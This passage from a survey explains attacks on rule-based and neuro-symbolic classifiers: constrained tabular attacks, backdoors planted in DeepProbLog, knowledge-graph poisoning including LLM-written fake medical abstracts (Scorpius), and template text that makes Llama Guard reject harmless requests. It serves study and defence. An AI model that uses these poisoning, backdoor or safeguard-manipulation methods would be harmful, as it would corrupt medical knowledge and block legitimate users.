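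As long as enough evidence survives, secrecy adds nothing to the guarantee. A valid certificate covers every change within the budget, including the one an attacker would choose after reading the rules, their weights and the program's code, so a certified pipeline meets Kerckhoffs' principle within that budget. Jia and colleagues cite MKA's success against Melacci and colleagues' rule check as a reason to want proofs. The rules in a certified pipeline don't have to be true for the certificate to hold, although false rules would probably lower certified accuracy by producing more wrong answers.

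However, the budgets are small. Each image in CARE has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each). If each value ranges from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 2.0 allows an attacker to change all of them by about 0.005, or to switch four of them between 0 and 1. A sticker on a road sign usually changes the image far more than that, so these certificates do not cover it.

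## Do limits on valid inputs hold the attacker back?

Researchers choose the perturbation budget that the image certificates cover. In some other fields, the domain itself limits which inputs are valid. A photograph with a few altered pixels is still a photograph, but an altered network record can describe traffic that cannot exist, as in the earlier example of UDP traffic with TCP flags. The attacker therefore has to fool the classifier and keep every record valid.

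Loan applications have similar limits. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, use loan data in which the monthly instalment I depends on the amount L, the interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ( (1 + R)^T − 1 )

For an invented loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is 332.14. An attacker who finds that the classifier favours small instalments can't enter 250 and leave the other values unchanged. He could extend the term to 60 months, but then the instalment has to be 222.44. As in the power grid, he has to change connected values together.

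Simonetto and colleagues point out that features computed from a real object always satisfy such rules. For example, an attacker who sends real packets cannot produce UDP traffic with TCP flags. This rule limits his possible attacks, but checking for violations will never catch him. The check catches only an attacker who can edit the record directly, for example by typing numbers into a form. Researchers who test a classifier by freely editing its input records may therefore exaggerate the danger, and enforcing the rules partly corrects this.

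### Learning the rules from data

Experts can write down some rules about network traffic, but Sheatsley and colleagues learn them from data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks, so the remaining rules hold for every record in the data.

Suppose there are two protocols, TCP and UDP, and three services: SSH for remote login, DNS for looking up addresses and NTP for setting clocks. The data contain four records: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. Two rules survive:

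- the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP;
- the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

The first rule means that SSH requires TCP, and the second means that NTP requires UDP. A record of SSH over UDP breaks the first rule, although the program was never given an invalid record.

The designer decides how many values a rule may list for each feature. At the strictest setting, the learned rules accept only exact copies of the training records. Sheatsley and colleagues used the loosest setting, which allows one value per feature, because it gives the attacker the most freedom. This setting can miss true rules. It would delete every rule learned from the four records above, since the ones about SSH and NTP each list two services.

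The researchers applied the method to two datasets. NSL-KDD contains network traffic from 1999, with normal connections and four kinds of attack. The other dataset describes 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The program learned 5,330 rules for the traffic and 1,995 for the web pages. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, so they reduced the traffic data from 41 features to 11, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

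Some of the learned rules match what experts know about the protocols. For example, a connection that the other side refuses carries no data. Another rule, however, requires failed attempts to connect to a particular service to be spread over many destinations. Almost all such attempts in the data came from attackers scanning a network. This rule describes how past attackers behaved, so a new attacker could break it without doing anything impossible.

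Legitimate records can also break learned rules. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from the training data alone, 1.7% of the traffic records and 0.45% of the web pages in the test data broke at least one. They suggest using such violations to detect changes in traffic patterns, so a violation does not always indicate an attack.

### How many attacks break the rules?

Sheatsley and colleagues first attacked the classifiers with PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard white-box attack that changes the input in small steps without enforcing the rules. After more than ten steps, on both datasets, at least 60% of the altered records were invalid, and the highest rate was 82%.

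They then gave the attacker the rules and a program that tries to repair invalid records by changing up to 20% of the features, starting with those that cause the most trouble. After the repair attempt, some records no longer fooled the classifier, and others were still invalid. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing data.

The scoring affects this figure, as it did in the tests of the rule check for images. Records that stay invalid count as correctly classified, and about 40% of PGD's altered web pages stayed invalid, which could account for the whole gain.

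PGD is also a poor starting point for this attacker because it changes many features at once and so breaks many rules. Sheatsley and colleagues designed CSP, an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of CSP's records were invalid, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's, and the repair program could fix almost all of CSP's invalid records. A validity check therefore stops few records from an attacker who chooses changes with the rules in mind, although a valid record still has to fool the classifier.

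The attacker must also preserve the purpose of the original input, since a flood of traffic that no longer overloads its target is useless. Nobody could replay the altered records on a real network, so the researchers kept each feature within the range seen for that kind of attack. For example, the packet rate of a flooding attack had to stay between about 0.75 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is only an approximation, because a record can stay within every range and still describe an attack that would not work.

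In early experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues required the record to stay valid after every step of the attack. The attack often got stuck because the valid records formed small, separate regions in the space of possible inputs. They take this as evidence that domains with constrained inputs are safer than images. It could also mean that an attack that moves in small steps is poorly suited to these domains.

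### Attacks that respect the rules

Simonetto and colleagues tested that possibility by comparing two attacks that both use the rules. Each rule has a penalty that is zero when the input satisfies it, much like the constraint loss φ for outputs. For the rule that a web address's hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, the penalty is

max( 0, hostname length − address length )

The first attack, C-PGD, has full access to the model and looks for a change within the budget that maximises

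classifier's loss − total penalty

The second, MoEvA2, needs the model's scores but not its weights. It compares many candidate inputs to find ones that combine a low score for the malicious class, a small change from the original input and a total penalty of zero.

The researchers attacked neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The table shows the percentage of malicious inputs that each attack turned into valid inputs that the model labelled harmless. For loans, a "malicious" input is an application the lender should reject.

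| Classifier and data | Attack that ignores the rules | C-PGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 0 | 9.9 | 97.5 |
| Neural network, botnet traffic | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Random forest, loans | 0 | not applicable | 41.5 |
| Random forest, botnet traffic | 0 | not applicable | 5.4 |
| Random forest, Windows malware | 0 | not applicable | 39.3 |
| Random forest, phishing addresses | 8.5 | not applicable | 31.9 |

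The botnet data come from a university network where hijacked computers were active, and 360 rules relate the data's features to one another. The attack that ignored these rules fooled the neural network every time, but never with a valid record. After the researchers repaired its records with a solver, all of them were valid but none fooled the network. C-PGD also failed, because the penalties for so many rules pulled its changes in different directions. MoEvA2 succeeded on every input, so testing only the other attacks would have overstated the protection the rules gave.

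The rules were the same for both classifiers, but MoEvA2 succeeded on only 5.4% of inputs against the random forest. A system's safety therefore depends heavily on its classifier as well as on the limits on valid inputs. The low figure may also reflect a weakness of MoEvA2.

Later work has made stronger tests of this kind easier to run, which matters because a benchmark built on C-PGD alone would have rated the undefended botnet network as perfectly safe. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) introduced CAA, an attack on tabular data (rows and columns, like loan records), and reported that it outperformed the best earlier attacks and was up to five times more efficient. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks on such data, tests robustness with CAA, which it describes as a combination of gradient-based and search-based attacks.

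*TabAttackBench* (2025) measures how often an attack succeeds and how noticeable its changes are. Neither is a measure of validity. A loan application can satisfy every formula and still look odd to a clerk, while an inconspicuous change to the instalment can make the application impossible.

### Can a defender invent extra rules?

If true rules make the search harder, a defender might add artificial ones. Simonetto and colleagues do this by combining pairs of influential features that the attacker can change. Each pair gives a new feature, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. The added rule requires the new feature to match this definition.

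Suppose the average loan is 15,000 over 43 months. An application for 10,000 over 36 months is below both averages, so the new feature is 0. If the attacker extends the term to 60 months, the feature must change to 1. The classifier also uses this feature, so the change may affect its answer. Because the feature jumps from 0 to 1, a gradient-based attack has no gradient to follow.

The next table shows MoEvA2's success rate, in per cent, when the attacker knows the added features and rules.

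| Classifier and data | No defence | Adversarial training | Added rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 97.5 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Neural network, botnet traffic | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | not tested |
| Random forest, loans | 41.5 | 3.9 | 19.7 | 0.8 |
| Random forest, botnet traffic | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Random forest, Windows malware | 39.3 | 37.7 | 28.5 | 29.0 |
| Random forest, phishing addresses | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 15.9 |

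The added rules lowered the attack's success rate in five of the six cases without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. The defences also slowed the attack on the loan network, where MoEvA2 needed about 100 rounds of search to achieve what had taken 12 without a defence. But four out of five attacks on that network still succeeded.

This attacker knew the rules but could have used them more simply. MoEvA2 changes each new feature separately and then penalises any mismatch. If he instead changed only the original features and recomputed the new ones from their definitions, he would never break an added rule, however many there were. A deployed system would do the recomputing for him, because it would calculate the new features from whatever application he submitted.

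The reported MoEvA2 tests do not include this attacker, so the fall in the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic may mean that the new features made the classifier harder to fool, or only that they hindered the search for adversarial examples. The added rules are arithmetic on features that the classifier already had and contain no facts about loans or computer networks, so any real benefit would come from the altered classifier, not from domain knowledge.

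### A score that additions cannot lower

In the attacks on loan and network traffic models, whether the rules hold the attacker back depends on how well the attacker can search for inputs that obey them and still fool the model. With a monotone malware detector, search doesn't help attackers who can only add features to a file, because adding features never lowers the file's malware score.

Many Android malware detectors check a program for a list of features, such as permission to send text messages. A simple detector gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of those it finds. Suppose a malicious program has two suspicious features with weights of 3 and 2, and the detector raises an alarm when the total is at least 0. If the attacker adds six harmless-looking features with a weight of −1 each, the total falls from 5 to −1, although the malicious code is still there.

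Herzog and colleagues avoid this cancellation in a detector called MalSets. A network converts each feature s into a list of numbers h₁(s), h₂(s) and so on. For each position j in the list, MalSets keeps only the largest value among all the features in the program S:

r_j(S) = max h_j(s), over all s in S

The score is a weighted sum of these values in which no weight is negative:

score(S) = b + Σ w_j · r_j(S), with every w_j ≥ 0

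Now let the attacker add any set of features A. The largest value in the combined set cannot be smaller than the largest value in the original one, so

r_j(S ∪ A) = max( r_j(S), r_j(A) ) ≥ r_j(S)

and therefore

score(S ∪ A) − score(S) = Σ w_j · ( r_j(S ∪ A) − r_j(S) ) ≥ 0

If the detector flagged the program before, it still flags it, whatever the attacker knows about the rule or the weights.

The whole function has to be monotone for the defence to work. Herzog and colleagues required non-negative weights only in the last layer of an ordinary neural network, and a white-box attacker still evaded the network every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

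Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be written as a monotone one if the features are suitably transformed. For example, the detector's own verdict can be the only feature. If no permitted change can turn "malicious" into "benign", that feature never falls. The result does not show which features to use, so they propose ERDALT, a framework that learns how to transform the features while it trains the monotone classifier.

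### What the guarantee costs

Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on 224,965 programs from Google Play, dated from 2021 to 2024. They trained the detectors on the first year and measured performance over the last 30 months. Each month, they gave the detectors correct labels for 400 new programs to learn from. The attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless programs, and their methods ranged from random choice to a white-box search.

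The white-box attack evaded every existing non-monotone detector at least 95.7% of the time, except RAMDA, which it evaded 64.4% of the time. No attack evaded any of the fully monotone detectors. The table shows how much that protection reduced performance on unattacked programs. It gives F1, the measure used earlier for PASCAL-Part, calculated here for malware alarms.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version, F1 (%) | Monotone version, F1 (%) |
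|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Largest value per position (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

For comparison, Herzog and colleagues cite Incer and colleagues' 2018 monotone detector for Windows programs, which had a detection rate about 13% lower.

If a harmless program contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the harmless program at least as high, so it can't flag the malicious program without also flagging the harmless one. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with all the features that the extraction program reports. MalSets can use all of them because a language model converts each feature's name into numbers, even if the name first appeared after training.

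Retraining reduces the advantage of a monotone design. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious program, and the detectors were retrained each month on some of the altered programs. The best ordinary detector reached an F1 of 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. When the attacker also tried to keep his programs out of the monthly sample, the best ordinary detector's F1 fell to 34.1%, while MalSets' stayed the same.

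An evasion rate of 0% also covers only malware that the detector recognised before the attack, so the guarantee does not protect against malicious programs that MalSets already misses. An attacker with several versions of a program could test them and release one that is not detected.

### Other properties that hold for every input

Monotonicity is suited to defending against attackers who can only add things to an input. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) train classifiers with a wider range of guarantees. These are global properties, which cover every possible input, whereas a certificate for an image covers only changes to that image. The wider coverage matters in security because new inputs often differ from the training data and attackers can choose unusual ones.

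The classifiers in that work can have five properties, separately or together:

- Monotonicity: the score only rises, or only falls, as a chosen feature increases.
- Stability: changing a chosen feature moves the score by no more than a fixed amount.
- High confidence: if the classifier is very sure that an input is malicious, changing features that are cheap to alter cannot reverse the verdict.
- Redundancy: to reverse such a verdict, the attacker has to change cheap features from every one of several groups.
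- Small neighbourhood: small changes to any of the features can move the score only a little.

The domain knowledge here is often about what it costs to change a feature. Anyone can create a Twitter account with few followers, but an account with many followers is expensive to buy. A designer can therefore require that the spam score never rises as the number of followers grows, so that a spammer can lower the score through that feature only by paying for more followers.

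The high-confidence property follows from a limit on how far the score can fall. Suppose the classifier labels an input malicious when its score F is at least 0, and converts F to a probability with the standard logistic function. A probability of 98% then corresponds to

F = ln( 0.98 / 0.02 ) ≈ 3.89

If cheap features can never lower any score by more than 3.89, an input that starts at 98% or higher cannot fall below 0.

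Chen and colleagues build each classifier from many small if-then rules and add up the scores of the rules that apply. A verifier then searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the required property. For example, websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency often run many background processes, so more processes should never make a site look safer. The verifier finds that the classifier scores a site with three processes as safer than an otherwise identical site with one. Training then adds a condition that rules out this pair, adjusts the classifier and runs the verifier again. When the verifier proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs. The method can end without finding a suitable classifier, although it found one in the reported experiments.

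Chen and colleagues trained a classifier with all five properties to detect Twitter spam accounts. It had a 5.4% lower true positive rate (the share of spam accounts it caught) and a 0.1% higher false positive rate than a standard set of boosted decision trees.

### Attacks outside the guarantees

The proof for MalSets assumes that every feature of the original program is still visible after the attack. An attacker can break this assumption by removing suspicious features or by disguising code so that the feature extractor no longer recognises it, which is called obfuscation. Herzog and colleagues treat both as outside their threat model. They call removing malicious features without breaking the program an open problem, but disguising them may not require removing anything the program needs.

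Monotonicity also doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. If the attacker puts suspicious features in harmless programs that the defender later trains on, the detector may learn to ignore those features. Its score would still never fall when content is added to a program, but a malicious program's score might be too low to raise an alarm.

Spammers can get around the properties for spam accounts in other ways. The high-confidence property does not cover an account that the classifier considers 97% likely to be spam, so a spammer can start with such an account and change its cheap features. The designer's judgement of which features are cheap can also become outdated. If the price of fake followers collapsed, the classifier would still satisfy its monotonicity property, but a spammer could cheaply lower his score by buying them.

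## What new weaknesses do rules bring?

A weakness comes from the rules if the attack that exploits it would fail on the same system without them. For example, if a system uses rules to decide which inputs to reject, an attacker could trick it into rejecting a legitimate photograph. Without the rules, the system would never reject anything, so this attack would be impossible. Poisoning the training data of a monotone malware detector doesn't exploit a new weakness, because an attacker who can do that could do the same to an ordinary detector.

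### Planting a backdoor in a system with rules

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, compared plain neural networks with DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic framework whose rules form a logic program. For each task, both models had the same image-processing layers, training data and settings. The plain network learned the final step to the answer, while DeepProbLog used a fixed program. There were four tasks:

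- Addition: the model sees an image of a handwritten digit, receives a second digit as a number, and gives the sum.
- Multiplication: the same, but with the product.
- Clothing: the model sees one garment or accessory, receives the category of another, and names the first. The rules allow only items that suit the same season and belong to different parts of the body.
- Driving: the model sees a traffic scene and recognises 21 yes-or-no concepts, from which the program derives whether to go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

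In the first three tasks, the second digit or item is the "context". The attacker is a dishonest supplier of training data who adds a trigger to 10% of the images and labels them with false answers. He cannot change the context or the program, and he doesn't know the model's design. To make DeepProbLog give a false answer, he has to make the network recognise a wrong concept from which the program derives that answer.

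The researchers used four published attacks with different triggers. BadNet adds a small patch, WaNet warps the image slightly, ReFool adds a reflection, and FTrojan alters the image's frequencies.

### Which answers can the attacker reach?

Suppose the trigger makes the network read every digit as 4. If the attacker wants a sum of 13, this works only when the context is 9. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target t as the largest share of contexts in which one planted concept leads to that target:

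R(t) = max over z of the share of contexts c for which K(z, c) = t

Here z is the planted concept and K(z, c) is the program's answer. If all ten contexts are equally common, the arithmetic tasks give three values:

- Any possible sum has a reachability of 1/10, because each planted digit gives that sum in at most one context.
- A product of 0 has a reachability of 1, because a planted 0 gives 0 in every context.
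- A product of 13 has a reachability of 0, because no two digits multiply to 13.

Every other possible product has a reachability of 1/10. A planted 4 gives 24 only when the context is 6, for instance.

Reachability limits the attack's success rate if the trigger always produces the same concept. Varying the concept should not help the attacker much, because the network's only input is the image, so the digit it outputs cannot depend on the context. In the driving task, all the concepts come from the image, so reachability is 1 if at least one combination of concepts leads to the target and 0 otherwise.

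The next table compares reachability, assuming equally common contexts, with BadNet's average success rate over five runs.

| Task and target | Reachability | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 0 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.079 |
| Sum of 9 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| Sum of 13 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.101 |
| Product of 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Product of 13 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
| Product of 24 | 0.1 | 0.807 | 0.100 |
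| Clothing: bag | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.816 |
| Clothing: T-shirt | 0.4 | 0.994 | 0.588 |
| Driving: forward | 1 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Driving: forward and stop | 0 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

No attack on DeepProbLog's addition exceeded 0.101, and none produced a product of 13. According to the paper's text, every attack on the plain network reached at least 0.84 for 13, but the table lists 0.599 for BadNet. The spread of the results suggests that BadNet worked in only three of the five runs.

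For "bag", BadNet, WaNet and ReFool all exceeded 0.8 against DeepProbLog, while FTrojan averaged 0.560 and varied widely between runs. The rules allow a bag in every season and with any item except another bag.

A defender who assumes that all contexts are equally common can underestimate reachability. For T-shirts, this assumption gives a reachability of 0.4, but BadNet reached 0.588. Trousers and bags were common contexts in the test data, and the rules allow a T-shirt with both. The actual context frequencies give a reachability of 0.605.

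The backdoor can also work much better in a favourable context than its average success rate suggests. Attacks that aimed for a sum of 0 rarely succeeded over all contexts, but in one breakdown they succeeded 96.6% of the time when the context was 0. The rules do little to stop an attacker who can wait for that context before showing the trigger.

The published rates seem to include images whose correct answer was already the target, although the paper's definition excludes them. For a product of 0, the breakdown includes 1,033 images with a context of 0, whose correct answer is 0 without any attack. A model with no working backdoor would therefore score about 0.19 for a product of 0 and 0.10 for a sum of 9. FTrojan, which failed on both arithmetic tasks, scored almost exactly these rates. Including these images barely affects the contrast between 0.999 and 0.000, but a rate of 0.098 for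 a sum of 9 does not by itself show that the backdoor worked.

### The network still learns the trigger

The rules did not stop DeepProbLog's neural network from learning the trigger. When Corallo and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the training data, images with the trigger already formed a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, earlier than in the plain network. The rules left this backdoor in place and only limited what an attacker could do with it, by preventing the trigger from producing certain answers.

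How much the rules help depends on which output the attacker wants. In the driving task, they blocked only the contradictory command to both go forward and stop. An attacker who wants a car to drive into a junction would choose "forward", and the rules gave almost no protection against this. The attacker could also plant "no action", which never occurs in the original data but does not break the rules. BadNet produced this output 99.3% of the time.

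In another set of tests, the attacker taught the model to give the next answer in the list, so a sum of 13 became 14. Any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The table leaves out FTrojan, which again failed on arithmetic.

| Task | Attack | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | BadNet | 0.984 | 0.926 |
| Addition | WaNet | 0.556 | 0.864 |
| Addition | ReFool | 0.820 | 0.832 |
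| Multiplication | BadNet | 0.798 | 0.516 |
| Multiplication | WaNet | 0.833 | 0.006 |
| Multiplication | ReFool | 0.912 | 0.127 |
| Clothing | BadNet | 0.997 | 0.783 |
| Clothing | WaNet | 0.983 | 0.738 |
| Clothing | ReFool | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| Driving | BadNet | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| Driving | WaNet | 0.441 | 0.429 |
| Driving | ReFool | 0.832 | 0.815 |

When the task is to add digits shown in images, the attack works if the network reads a digit as one higher than it is. The program then adds correctly but gives a sum that is one too high. The attack fails only on an image of a 9, because there is no higher digit.

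WaNet's result on addition suggests that rules can make a backdoor easier to plant. When Corallo and colleagues compared several WaNet settings, the attack with the weaker warp succeeded on 40–56% of images against the plain network and 76–85% against DeepProbLog. With a warp twice as strong, it succeeded on 86–89% against both. This may be because DeepProbLog only has to learn to misread ten digits, while the plain network has to learn how the trigger changes the answer in each context.

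Multiplication looks much safer, which Corallo and colleagues attribute to its large number of possible answers. But the study's attacker also chose each false answer from the correct answer alone, ignoring the context. If the digit is 3 and the context is 5, the correct product is 15 and the attacker aims for 16, which no digit multiplied by 5 can give. An attacker who used the context could aim for 20, the answer for a digit of 4. If every false answer came from reading the digit as one too high, the false answers would be consistent with the rules. The low success rates may not hold against such an attacker.

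### Poisoning the concepts as well

The study tests one framework on single-image tasks, and its attacker can poison only the final answers. Corallo and colleagues suggest testing an attacker who can also poison the concept labels. Such an attacker could take pictures of stop signs that carry a trigger, label them as round signs with the number 80, and give "speed limit 80" as the answer, without breaking any rule. The rules do not create this weakness, since a plain network could learn the same false answer, but the false concepts would also supply a false explanation for it.

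Researchers have used concepts to plant backdoors in concept bottleneck models, a related type of model. These models predict concepts and then derive a class from them, usually through a learned step instead of written rules. *CAT* (2024) poisons the concepts in the training data so that a chosen combination leads to the attacker's class. According to *Guarding the Gate* (2024), which proposes a defence, the attack is meant to leave the model behaving normally unless that combination is present.

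*CAT* acknowledges that the backdoor is hard to trigger, because an attacker who can only submit an image cannot set the concepts directly. The backdoor is hidden in the learned step from concepts to classes, which a fixed logic program does not have. To fool DeepProbLog, the attacker would have to corrupt the network that recognises the concepts.

### Concepts that satisfy the rules but mean something else

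A neuro-symbolic model can also learn the wrong concepts even when no one attacks it. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call it a reasoning shortcut when a model gives accurate answers but its concepts do not have the meanings their names suggest.

In the earlier example, the alarm should sound exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. Suppose one network sees both the video and the seismic readings, and developers train it only on whether the alarm should sound. The network could report every burglary as an earthquake and vice versa, and the alarm would still be right every time.

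In general, let z be the true concepts and α(z) the concepts that the network reports. Training on the answers cannot detect the mistake if

K(α(z)) = K(z)

for every training example. The alarm has four possible situations. The network must report "neither" when nothing happens, but it can report any of the other three situations as any of those three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning the concepts, all of which give the right alarm, although only one has the right meanings. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, establish this link formally, by relating shortcuts to the solutions that minimise the training loss.

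This weakness arises because developers use the rule to teach the network concepts they have not labelled. A plain network trained to sound the alarm has no "burglary" output for anyone to trust. The shortcut becomes harmful when someone uses the concept for another purpose, such as deciding whether to call the police.

Labelling examples of a burglary alone, an earthquake alone and both together would rule out the other 26 assignments. The labelling takes much more work with more concepts. The 21 driving concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, although rules and experience exclude many of them.

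*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) notes that labelling concepts on many examples is costly, and that cheaper remedies, such as training the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts, fail in harder tests. It proposes an architecture based on prototypes and shows that this greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if inputs form clusters. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts.

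Corallo and colleagues say that an attacker could, in theory, use shortcuts to corrupt a model while its answers still satisfied the rules, but they do not demonstrate this. An attacker might encourage a shortcut by removing the labelled examples that would rule it out, without adding a trigger or a false label.

Their arithmetic tasks could hardly have tested it. If the sum is 13 and the context is 8, the digit can only be 5, so correct training answers leave no freedom to redefine the digits. The driving task leaves much more freedom, but the published results measure only the correctness of the actions, not of the concepts.

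### Corrupting the knowledge itself

A system that consults a body of knowledge gives attackers a reason to corrupt that knowledge, as well as other targets such as the training images.

In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) studied systems that answer questions from a graph of facts. An analyst might ask how to stop malware that targets a certain program, and the system would follow links from the program to the malware and then to a remedy. Real graphs have missing links, so these systems represent facts and questions as points in a mathematical space and look for the answer nearest to the question.

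The ROAR attack adds a limited number of false facts to a knowledge graph. The attacker builds his own system from part of the real graph, works out how its points would have to move to bring his chosen answer closest to the query, and looks for facts that would move them that way. Each false fact has to be plausible, meaning that the graph already contains that kind of link between those kinds of things. A check that only tests whether an attack type can be linked to a piece of malware would therefore accept a false link between the two.

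One test used a medical graph with 5.6 million facts, half of which the attacker knew. The attacker added false facts to make throat lozenges come up as the treatment in questions that mentioned a sore throat. The share of those questions with lozenges among the top five answers rose from 10% to 86%. For other treatment questions, the share with a correct answer in the top five fell by only one percentage point, so routine testing would probably miss the attack.

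The attacker could also add "bait evidence" to the question, much as a malware author might give a program extra symptoms for an analyst to notice. With both methods, lozenges appeared in the top five 97% of the time. Bait doesn't change the graph, so checking the stored facts would not stop this part of the attack.

An attacker can corrupt a graph that a program builds from published papers by planting a false abstract, without direct access to the graph. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Scorpius, which writes such abstracts to promote a drug as a treatment for a disease. Scorpius chooses a link that is missing from the graph and would help the drug but attract little suspicion. It then has ChatGPT write an abstract to create that link, and rewrites the text with a biomedical language model.

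One simulation added a single fake abstract, promoting a drug for a disease, to the 3,818,528 real abstracts used to build a knowledge graph. In 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs tested, the drug rose from the top 1,000 candidates for the disease into the top ten. A strict filter for suspicious links reduced the effect. Graphs built from preprints were more vulnerable than those built from peer-reviewed papers, and larger, more varied graphs were harder to poison.

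Unreliable papers already reach such systems without a targeted attack. *Predatory Medicine* (2022) found 47,051 publications in the medical database PubMed from predatory journals, which charge authors but do little or no proper review. Some of that material appeared in the output of medical AI systems.

An attacker can use the logical patterns in a knowledge graph to spread false facts. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021) describes an attack that uses patterns such as symmetry, where "A is married to B" implies "B is married to A". The attacker adds false facts from which the model infers more false facts, and these lower the model's ranking of a true fact. The attack works better on models that are more sensitive to the pattern, so a model's ability to make these inferences also helps the attacker.

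A poisoned graph is especially harmful when a defender uses it to check other information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study by Alber and colleagues that used a medical knowledge graph to detect harmful statements from a language model. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, and 81.3% of the statements it flagged were harmful. If an attacker also added a false treatment to the graph, the check could confirm the model's false statement.

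### Corrupting a list of rules

An attacker with access to a written list of rules could loosen a rule instead of adding a false one. When Melacci and colleagues tested accidental errors in rules, loosened rules did the most harm. A loosened rule is still true, so testing the list on clean images would not reveal the change.

Rules learned from data are easier to remove. With the algorithm that Sheatsley and colleagues used for network traffic, one false record of SSH over UDP would delete the rule that SSH requires TCP. Similarly, one training image with a boat beside a stop sign would make the context check that Cai and colleagues attacked accept that pair from then on. These attacks follow from how the methods work but are not experimental results. A designer could require several exceptions before dropping a rule, though this would also keep more false rules.

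### Making the system reject legitimate inputs

It can be much easier to make a rule check reject an input than to get a false answer past it. In the motorbike example, the attacker had to change all four outputs to get the picture accepted as a cat, but only has to raise "animal" from 0.1 to 0.9 to get it rejected. The picture then counts as both a vehicle and an animal, and φ rises from 0.278 to 0.911, above the rejection threshold of 0.5.

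An attacker can benefit from making a classifier reject an image. He could put a sticker on a road sign so that the classifiers in passing cars reject it, or alter the images that someone else submits. He gains little from having his own picture rejected, unless he wants to flood human reviewers with work. The scoring that Melacci and colleagues used would count these forced rejections as successes for the defence.

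Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested forced rejections on safeguards that block unsafe requests to chatbots. The attacker adds a short piece of text to the template that a victim's software attaches to every request. The attacker might exploit a software flaw or persuade the victim to download a malicious template. The safeguard then classifies the victim's harmless requests as unsafe and rejects them.

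To find the text, the attack starts with an openly harmful request and repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of the request, keeping versions that still cause rejections but are shorter and less obviously harmful. With full access to Llama Guard 3, a model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, the attack found English-only additions, averaging 30 characters, that caused the model to block 97.4% of safe requests. Without access to the model's internals, the best version caused it to block 86.6%. Against GPT-4o, the attack caused at most 15.5% of safe requests to be blocked.

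The two defences that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced the attack's success, but with them the safeguard, Llama Guard, caught less than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones when there was no attack.

Llama Guard learned its criteria from examples, so these experiments do not measure how well a logical rule check would resist attack. They do show that the weakness comes from rejection in general, so a detector without rules, such as Neural Rejection, could have it too. Written rules make the attack simpler because the attacker can see exactly which contradictions to create.

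### Are consistent errors harder for people to notice?

If a wrong answer satisfies the rules, a reader can't detect the error from the list of labels alone. A neuro-symbolic model can make the error more convincing by reasoning correctly from false concepts, so a reader who checks only the reasoning will find no mistake.

This argument is strongest when the person cannot see the original input. Anyone looking at the photograph can tell that a motorbike is not a cat, however well the labels fit together. Listing the concepts may even help, because a driver who sees "octagon" beside a picture of a round sign has another chance to notice the mistake. A false medical claim can be harder to catch, because checking the source may take expert knowledge and hours of reading.

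The evidence on whether people can detect Scorpius's false abstracts is indirect. Yang and colleagues suggest in their summary that readers could not detect them efficiently, because the text had better perplexity than ChatGPT's. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, not whether a doctor would believe it. They also found that 78.2% of the false abstracts passed the strict setting of a detector based on GPT-4, but this too measures a program's judgement rather than a person's.

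*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) has material closer to what a human test would need. Its benchmark contains plausible but misleading evidence, such as outdated guidelines and facts about a similar disease, and it underwent independent human medical validation. But that validation doesn't show whether people would notice such evidence during ordinary work.

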